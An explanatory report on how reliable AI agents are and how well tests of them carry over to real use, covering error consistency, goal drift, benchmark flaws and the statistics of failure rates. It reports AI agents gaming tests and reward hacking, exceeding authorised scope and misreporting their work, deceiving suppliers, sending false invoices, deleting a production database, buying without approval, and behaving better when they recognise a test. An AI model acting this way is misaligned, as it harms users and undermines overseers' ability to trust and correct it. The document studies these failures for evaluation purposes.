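Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Those questions are also harder, so the researchers split each question's runs into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors were less consistent in the half with more reasoning. Splitting the software runs by number of actions gave the same result.

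This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may reason longer because it is torn between two answers, or a long argument may support more of the possible answers than a short one. If longer reasoning were itself the cause, raising the models' reasoning budgets should have increased error-incoherence, but it fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In the small models that imitated a search program (47,000 to 5 million parameters), bias fell faster than variance as size increased.

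The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias didn't change. If half of a model's error is bias, averaging can remove at most the other half. Like voting, averaging is often impractical for actions that an agent can't undo.

### What the measure means on a pass-or-fail test

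For software problems, the researchers scored each unit test, a small check of whether the code works, as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Let p be the chance that a run passes. The target is 1 and the average outcome is p, so

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p.

On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence is p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p, where p is the success rate. If an agent's success rate rises from 20% to 80%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.8, whatever its goals are.

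With many tests of equal weight, the measure equals the chance that, after a failed run, the agent would pass the same test on another try. Four hypothetical agents illustrate which comparisons this allows.

| Agent | Success rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Has a 50% chance on every test | 50% | 0.5 |
| Always passes half the tests and always fails the rest | 50% | 0 |
| Has a 90% chance on every test | 90% | 0.9 |
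| Always passes 90% of the tests and always fails the rest | 90% | 0 |

When two agents have the same success rate, the measure shows which one would benefit from a second attempt. It is misleading when comparing the first and third agents, because the third has a higher error-incoherence even though it fails a fifth as often as the first, and neither has any goal of its own.

This may explain some of the findings on model size. Larger models answer more of the hard questions correctly, which by itself tends to raise error-incoherence. The formula for multiple-choice questions is different, but error-incoherence still tends to rise with accuracy. If a model picks one of four options each time, is right with probability p, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, squared errors give an error-incoherence of 1/3 + 2p/3.

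A higher success rate can't explain the finding on reasoning length, because models do worse on questions that take more reasoning, but a different mixture of questions might. The few failures on an easy set may come from questions the model always gets wrong, perhaps because the answer key is faulty, while a hard set may have many questions the model gets right only some of the time. The comparison of runs on the same question is more convincing because the two halves had similar accuracy.

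A pass-or-fail score also leaves out how an agent fails. An agent that fails 30 times in 30 different ways has an error-incoherence of zero, the same as one that cheats the same way every time. Conversely, an agent with a constant aim can look inconsistent. If it tries to approve every undeserved refund but the refund tool is down half the time, its error-incoherence is 0.5.

### Criticism and replies

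*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an essay by the LessWrong user RobertM, objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It rates a model with tiny variance and even smaller bias as highly incoherent, although the model makes almost no errors, and rates a broken model that gives the same answer to every question as coherent. An AI could therefore have high error-incoherence and still be very effective at pursuing goals that people don't want.

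RobertM also thinks the paper's abstract is selective about the results on model size. He argues that in most experiments, the consistency of errors increased with model size or didn't change. For the Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. He adds that the small models trained to imitate a search program failed because they lacked ability, so their bias is poor evidence about AI systems that can do what people want but aim at something else.

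One of the researchers on *The Hot Mess of AI* replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the team's writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. He suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The paper's abstract now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence". The team still holds that larger models don't reliably make more consistent errors, and that the link between longer tasks and inconsistent errors is robust.

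In another dispute, RobertM says the paper assumes that the AI has no hidden goal of its own. The team replies that an AI with such a goal would repeatedly reach the same unwanted outcome, which would count as bias. That is correct if the test includes a situation in which the AI acts on its goal, but science questions probably don't include one.

Hägele and colleagues recognise a more important limit, which is that their tasks had clear right answers. They divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. Where an objective is badly chosen, they worry that this gap will come to dominate the error, because a more capable model gets closer to whatever its training rewards. Their account therefore allows for agents that consistently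 pursue the wrong goal.

### Drifting away from an assigned goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal as a run goes on. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm, where the agent managed a portfolio with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. The agent also received news stories and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but none instructed it to switch goals.

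The drift score compares how much of the budget went to suitable investments with and without this pressure. If an agent invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal when left alone and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted to some degree, with 20 runs per condition. When the goal was profit and the prompt simply stated it, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agents to pursue that goal alone and ignore emissions reduced drift significantly.

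In a harder version, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal first and then return to its main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its main goal after 16 steps on the temporary one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still followed its main goal almost entirely after 64.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so input length was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random text, drift increased with the number of these responses. They concluded that agents were mainly copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this conclusion were not statistically significant.

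This resembles self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors lead to new ones. It also shows why consistent errors don't prove that a model has a wrong goal. An agent that keeps buying oil stocks because it bought them before makes the same kind of mistake each time, but it may not have adopted profit as a goal.

Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation and found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. The researchers then had newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. An airline that replaces its model halfway through a long job may therefore need to give the new one a clean summary.

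The failures that Menon and colleagues observed were partly random and partly systematic. They all led away from the assigned goal, but most models varied considerably over ten runs. Some of the drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini struggled when the prompt didn't say that the budget included stocks it already held, and did well when the prompt said so.

Programming agents provide stronger evidence of systematic failure. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by giving them 12 requests per run and a rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule required the agent to reuse a stored login for speed instead of checking it again before sensitive operations. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule.

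By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking that rule in all ten runs. Comments in favour of speed over security had much less effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 also tended to drift towards security and privacy when the comments supported them, whereas Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy for more useful data. Each model failed more in one direction than the other, which Saebo and colleagues attribute to values it learned in training. Arike and colleagues similarly noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty.

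A customer might repeatedly tell a refund agent that refusing her would be cruel. Five copies of the agent reading the same conversation could all give in, so a vote wouldn't help. The programming study used small codebases and forced the agent to choose between two options, so its violation rates don't predict how often a refund agent would give in. Breaking the rule in the agent's instructions was also often the safer engineering choice.

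Error-incoherence can misclassify this kind of drift because its value depends on when researchers measure it. If five of ten runs have broken the rule by a certain step, the success rate there is 50% and error-incoherence is 0.5, so the process looks half random. Once all ten have broken it, error-incoherence is zero and the same process looks entirely systematic.

### Scoring well without doing the task

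Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. The clearest example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated on software tasks in June. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

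The model's time horizon, the length of task it should complete half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measure of the model's ability. An airline that saw only the highest figure might give the model far longer tasks than it can do honestly.

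After METR excluded runs with cheating, it had no data for several long tasks, which means every run of those tasks involved cheating. Random slips probably wouldn't recur every time and would rarely raise the score, so these failures look systematic. But they don't show that the model values high scores in every situation, because METR believes that prompt and task wording also affects how often a model cheats.

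Two later cases at OpenAI also involved purposeful actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test. In its account, the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked rather than stealing answers. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the model in September because in internal tests it exceeded its authorised scope and sometimes misreported what it had done.

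GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour may come from pursuing the assigned task without enough regard for its limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that OpenAI finds it difficult to make a model persistent while keeping it in scope. If training rewards finished tasks more reliably than it penalises overstepping, a more capable model could become both more persistent and less obedient. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI had not identified the cause when it shelved the model.

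### What would separate the explanations

Random error best explains failures that change from run to run, such as a wrong digit in a booking number or a forgotten identity check. A wrong goal better explains failures that serve the same purpose across many runs, especially when they involve several deliberate steps. But some failures are consistent without serving any purpose. In the experiment with 196 tool calls, for example, several runs skipped the same part of the calculation, though skipping it didn't benefit the agent.

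An airline could distinguish these cases by changing one thing at a time. Suppose its agent often pays more compensation than the rulebook allows.

| Test | Random slips | Misunderstood rule | Wrong goal, such as high customer ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same request 30 times | The amounts vary in both directions | The agent makes the same mistake each time | The agent usually favours the customer, perhaps in different ways |
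| Make the rule clearer | Little changes | The overpayments stop | The overpayments continue or take another form |
| Block payments above the limit | Other errors continue as before | The agent pays the permitted amount | The agent looks for another benefit to offer |
| Retrain without rewarding ratings | Little changes | Little changes | The overpayments become rarer |

These are predictions, and a real agent may show a mixture. The airline would have to record what the agent tried to do as well as whether it passed, since a pass-or-fail score can't separate the last two columns. The blocking test is especially useful because a clerk who mistyped an amount has no reason to look for another way to pay it, while an agent trying to please the customer might offer a voucher instead.

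OpenAI may soon produce the kind of evidence described in the last row. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep the same base model, investigate the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. If the model then stays in scope across many unfamiliar tasks, the old rewards were probably at fault. If it improves only on tasks like those in training, it may have learned where the limits apply without learning to respect limits in general.

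All these tests assume that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, and was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. METR warns that if future models show far less misbehaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

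## Whether test results carry over to real use

Before an airline lets an agent issue refunds, it will probably test the agent on simulated requests. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the test targets. Outcome validity means that the agent passes if and only if it has completed the task. Many popular tests have failed at least one of these conditions. The test must also resemble the airline's own work, because an agent can legitimately earn a good score with invented customers and still do badly with real ones. Where researchers have tried agents in both simulated and real businesses, the agents have usually done much better in the simulations.

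### What the tests simulate

Most tests of agents use a scripted environment, a copy of a website, database or computer that researchers write in ordinary code. The same action on the same data has the same effect every time, so a program can compare the final state with the correct one. Writing such an environment takes a lot of work, which limits how many tools it has.

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids most of the work of building tools for a test by having a language model simulate them. The developer only describes a tool, such as one that makes bank transfers. When the agent calls it, GPT-4 writes a plausible result, and another copy of the model later reads the record of the run and rates how safe it was. No money moves, so researchers can test dangerous requests without causing real harm. But the emulator may invent a result that no real bank would return.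 In the same study, people who checked the failures ToolEmu found judged a little over two-thirds of them to be realistic.

Tests of service agents, such as τ-bench, also have a language model play the customer. Agents have improved greatly on these tasks since 2024.

### A simulated vending business

A refund takes a few minutes, but some agents will have to work for months, with early decisions affecting later ones. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests this by having an agent run a simulated vending machine business. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that has agents run simulated and real businesses. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It emails wholesalers, orders stock, sets prices, and instructs a second agent that fills the machine and collects the cash. If a wholesaler it emails really exists, GPT-4o writes the reply using information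 about that company from the web.

A formula simulates the customers. For each product, GPT-4o generates a normal price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to the price. With an elasticity of −2, a price 10% above normal cuts sales by 20%. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and adds random noise. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting unsold stock at its wholesale price.

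Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 and o3-mini with $907, while a person who played once, for five hours, reached $844. However, Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, compared with four for o3-mini. In its shortest run, Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Such breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's memory filled up.

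Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and scores models only on their bank balance. GPT-6 Astra leads its table with an average of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The record has risen by about $822 a month, but newer models don't always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5.

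A bank balance doesn't show how the agent earned the money. All three models in that September test deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Under the agent's instructions, only its balance counts, so a dollar gained by lying raises the score as much as any other.

Developers have tried to train this behaviour away. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French report from September 2026, a competitive version of the test exposed collusion and deception by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic used the findings in training Opus 4.8, which deceived less. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5, fabricated supplier bids. A good result for one model may therefore be a poor guide to how the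 next will behave.

*AutoVend* (2026) describes a growing set of similar tests, which simulate online shops, a supermarket and a cross-border store. Some also trace gains and losses to particular actions, because the final outcome explains little about why an agent succeeded or failed. An airline could likewise work out which of its agent's decisions caused it to overpay.

### Errors in the tests

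Faulty tests can make agents look worse than they are. When Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, they left out 24 airline tasks in which Cuadron and colleagues had found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Without those tasks, agents across the board were significantly more accurate.

Faults in a test can also inflate an agent's score. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty responses passes all of these tasks. It therefore scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%. Suppose another agent passes 30 of 50 tasks, or 60%. If 19 of those passes come from tasks that require no change to the database, the agent has completed only 11 of the 31 tasks that require a change, or 35%.

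Zhu and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. The table lists some of the flaws as of 2025.

| Test | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as a correct refusal | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | The agent can overwrite the files that check its work | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
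| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | The checks vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Scores are about 31 percentage points too high |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on websites | A certain command in the log counts as success even if it never ran | Scores are 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the test came out, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

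Some of these faults are easy to find. Before testing its refund agent, the airline could run the same test on a program that does nothing and on another that prints every record it can reach. If either scores well, the scoring is too lenient. The airline could also write a script that performs the correct steps for each task. If the script fails, the task or its answer key is wrong.

### Answers within the agent's reach

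An agent that can browse the web or read files may find a test's answers instead of working them out. When the Princeton team audited its own setup for GAIA, a test of general assistants, it found three ways this could happen, according to Princeton University's tracker. In one case, the file containing each task's input also contained the correct answer. The agent was given only part of that file, but it had access to the folder where the whole file was stored. The team removed the answers.

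Folder names also included the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell it was taking a well-known test. The team removed the name. Finally, many tasks require web browsing, and the agent often went straight to a site with a copy of the answers. The team blocked the common sites that host them, but an agent could still find a copy elsewhere.

The same audit found faults that had hurt the agent's performance. The agent failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because it lacked the necessary software, and it had a function for reading files but none for writing them. Someone who saw only the final score could not have detected these problems. Companies that publish test results should therefore publish the runs too, so that others can check how the agent reached its answers.

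### Simulated people

Real customers misremember dates, change their minds, leave halfway through and sometimes lie, unlike the simulated customers in τ-bench. Such differences can make a test easier or harder than real use. A real customer might notice that the agent has chosen the wrong Saturday and correct it, while a simulated one with no instructions about the date might agree.

Andon Labs learned from running real vending machines how they differed from its simulation. It then rewrote the simulation so that suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or change the terms of a deal, trusted suppliers may go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. These changes make the test harder in ways the company has seen matter, but the simulated suppliers and customers still do only what their designers thought of.

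An airline could measure the gap between test results and real use by having its staff play the customer in the same tasks where a language model did. If the agent succeeds much less often with the staff, the simulated customers are too easy. However, staff are a poor substitute for real travellers who are worried and have their own money at stake.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, as when GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment in METR's 2026 tests. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models records from both tests and ordinary use. The best models told the two apart far better than chance, but not as well as people did.

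A model may recognise a test without acting differently because of it. In 2025, Anthropic checked whether recognition affected behaviour by suppressing the internal activity that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to represent being tested. The model then misbehaved somewhat more in some cases, which suggests that its good behaviour in tests depended partly on recognising them.

A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose a refund agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of requests that it believes are tests and in 2% of those it believes are real. If it recognises 90% of test requests and never mistakes a real request for a test, its violation rate in the test will be

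0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%.

With real customers the rate will be 2%, about seven times as high. Nobody has measured these numbers for a refund agent, but running more tests would only give a more precise estimate of the rate in tests, not the rate with real customers.

More realistic tests should help, such as tests that use real requests with the names changed and leave out clues like a benchmark's name. Reading the model's reasoning helps less, because a model may recognise a test without writing this down. The most direct check is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in a random sample of its real work.

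### Real shops and real money

In early 2025, Andon Labs installed a vending machine in Anthropic's offices for a trial called Project Vend. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, early models gave products away, refused good deals and made up physical objects. Yet in the simulation that Backlund and Petersson published that February, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten the human player on average. The simulation couldn't have revealed the giveaways, because it used a formula to represent customers, who therefore couldn't ask for discounts.

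By late 2025 the leading models ran the office machine at a profit, so results improved in real use as well as in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales (not profit). Futurism reports a less successful trial, in which an agent with a starting balance of $1,000 ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices while a second agent acted as its chief executive. The kiosk's purchases included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business ended in financial ruin.

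Running a shop involves work that running a vending machine doesn't, such as managing staff. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco store that opened in April 2026 and is run by an agent named Luna. Luna started with a budget of $100,000, and the rent is $7,500 a month. It wrote an attendance policy for the staff and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for the policy. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. In July, when another employee opened the store 91 minutes late, Luna recorded the incident as "no issue". By mid-September the shop had not made a profit.

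Agents have also done badly when they had to start a business. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 businesses that AI agents invented and launched with real money. The businesses had made 12 sales between them, and all were losing money, with losses totaling $2,742. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue and had spent about $360, plus around $2,800 on running the models. One model was idle for more than 40 hours straight. Another, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices.

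These losses are a good reason not to treat a simulated balance as a forecast of real profit, but they don't contradict the high balances in Vending-Bench 2. A vending machine comes with a location and passing customers, while a new business has to find its own, and 72 hours is a short time to do that. The accounts of these losses also come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the subject, including Andon Labs, which now offers a platform for running businesses with agents.

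The simulations gave better warning of the kinds of failure to expect. In the original Vending-Bench, agents lost track of orders and used their tools less and less, much as Luna lost track of its policy and other agents slept. Agents told to maximise money have also deceived simulated suppliers and billed real strangers. These cases involved different models, so the match is only rough. Still, a company that sees its agent lie in a simulation should assume that it might lie to customers.

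### Serious failures behind an ordinary score

The overall success rate can hide the most serious failures. In 2025, Replit's programming assistant deleted a production database, which holds the live data a business depends on. Losing that data could ruin a company, but a test that scores the final result would record the deletion as a failed task, the same as a misspelled name.

The same year, OpenAI's agent Operator exposed a different gap when it bought eggs without approval. Geoffrey Fowler, a journalist, had asked it only to find cheap ones. Operator might have passed a test that checked only whether the order contained the right eggs. τ-bench has the same gap because it doesn't check for the customer's confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the agents in both incidents had been judged capable in internal assessments.

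Some newer tests score conduct separately. ShellBench draws on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents and sets everyday tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts and in about 10% of those that generally produced the correct result. In one task they overlooked a child who needed picking up from school in 79.5% of cases, and in another they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%. GPT-6 Astra had the best score but completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three identical runs.

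Scores also depend on the scaffold. The model Muse Wonder Full succeeded in 56% of attempts with one scaffold and 38.1% with another. The researchers didn't test the companies' own consumer products, so users of those products may see different results. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that, in a trial with physical robot arms, new control software raised the success rate from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10 with the same model. An airline should therefore test the complete agent it plans to use, including its tools and shield.

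Partial credit also causes confusion. Laurente-Ticong notes that the best model on a simulated robot test scored 71 out of 100 but completed only 61 of its 100 attempts. A partly finished task may be useful in a warehouse, but an agent that cancels a customer's trip without refunding it does her little good.

### How many runs without a failure

Suppose an airline has fixed all these problems and wants to show that its agent makes a serious mistake in no more than one request in 1,000. If the true failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of n requests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The airline can be 95% confident that the rate is below p if such a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance at that rate:

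(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. Turning the formula round, the airline needs about 3/p requests without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Requests needed with no failure | Requests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | About 470,000 |

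The Princeton team expects high-stakes autonomous work to need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. Demonstrating that would take between 3,000 and 300,000 requests without a failure. Aviation's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and demonstrating it would take three billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. No one can establish such a rate by testing alone, so engineers also have to analyse the design and limit what each part can do.

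An agent that only just meets the standard will nearly always fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in 1,000, it has a 5% chance of handling 3,000 requests without a mistake. An agent with a rate of one in 10,000 has a 74% chance. The airline therefore needs either an agent that is considerably better than the standard or a much larger test that allows some failures.

Existing tests are far too small for such claims. If an agent had passed all 130 of the Princeton team's standard runs on τ-bench, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 2.3%. But those runs covered only 26 tasks, and repeating a task reveals little about other tasks. With one run of each task, the limit would be about 11%. Small tests can't reliably rank agents either. In Android Developers' *Android Bench 2.0*, which has 30 long programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 32.7% and GPT-6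 Astra 28.0%. The 95% range for Opus runs from 18.7% to 47.3%, so another test could easily reverse their order.

Running 3,000 simulated refunds would cost less than $1,000 at the $0.32 per task that He and colleagues reported for Claude Opus 4.6 without protection. Writing 3,000 different, realistic requests with correct answers would cost far more. If the agent recognises the tests, or the simulated customers are too easy to handle, 3,000 runs without a failure would be weak evidence of its failure rate in real use.

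### Evidence that would justify relying on tests

The best evidence that a test carries over to real use is a record of correct predictions. An airline could use its test to predict the rate of wrong refunds for several versions of its agent, record the predictions, and then measure the actual rates in real use. If the predictions ranked the versions correctly and were close to the actual rates, the airline would have good reason to trust the test for the next version.

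The airline could first have the agent propose actions for real requests while clerks continue to make the decisions. This would show how the agent handles real messages and records without putting money at risk, but not how customers would respond to it, because they would still be talking to a clerk. The airline could then let the agent issue small refunds by itself, with a shield limiting the amounts and clerks auditing a random sample.

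At 10,000 requests a day, the airline would have 3,000 cases within hours, and a clerk would need about 100 hours to check them at two minutes each. But a single day would be a poor sample, since it might not include a storm or a holiday. The airline should spread the audit over several months and look at unusual requests separately. If group bookings make up 5% of requests, 3,000 cases will include about 150 of them. Even if the agent handles all 150 correctly, its failure rate on group bookings could be as high as 2%.

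The evidence also goes out of date. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends retesting at regular intervals, because companies update their models often and a new version isn't always more reliable. It also proposes that companies report incidents in a standard form, as pilots do through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Such reports would help identify failures too rare for one airline to see in its own audits.

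When audit and test results differ, the airline should rely on the audits and find out what the test leaves out. For example, if the agent gives away money in real use but never did in simulations, the simulated customers may not have been asking for it.
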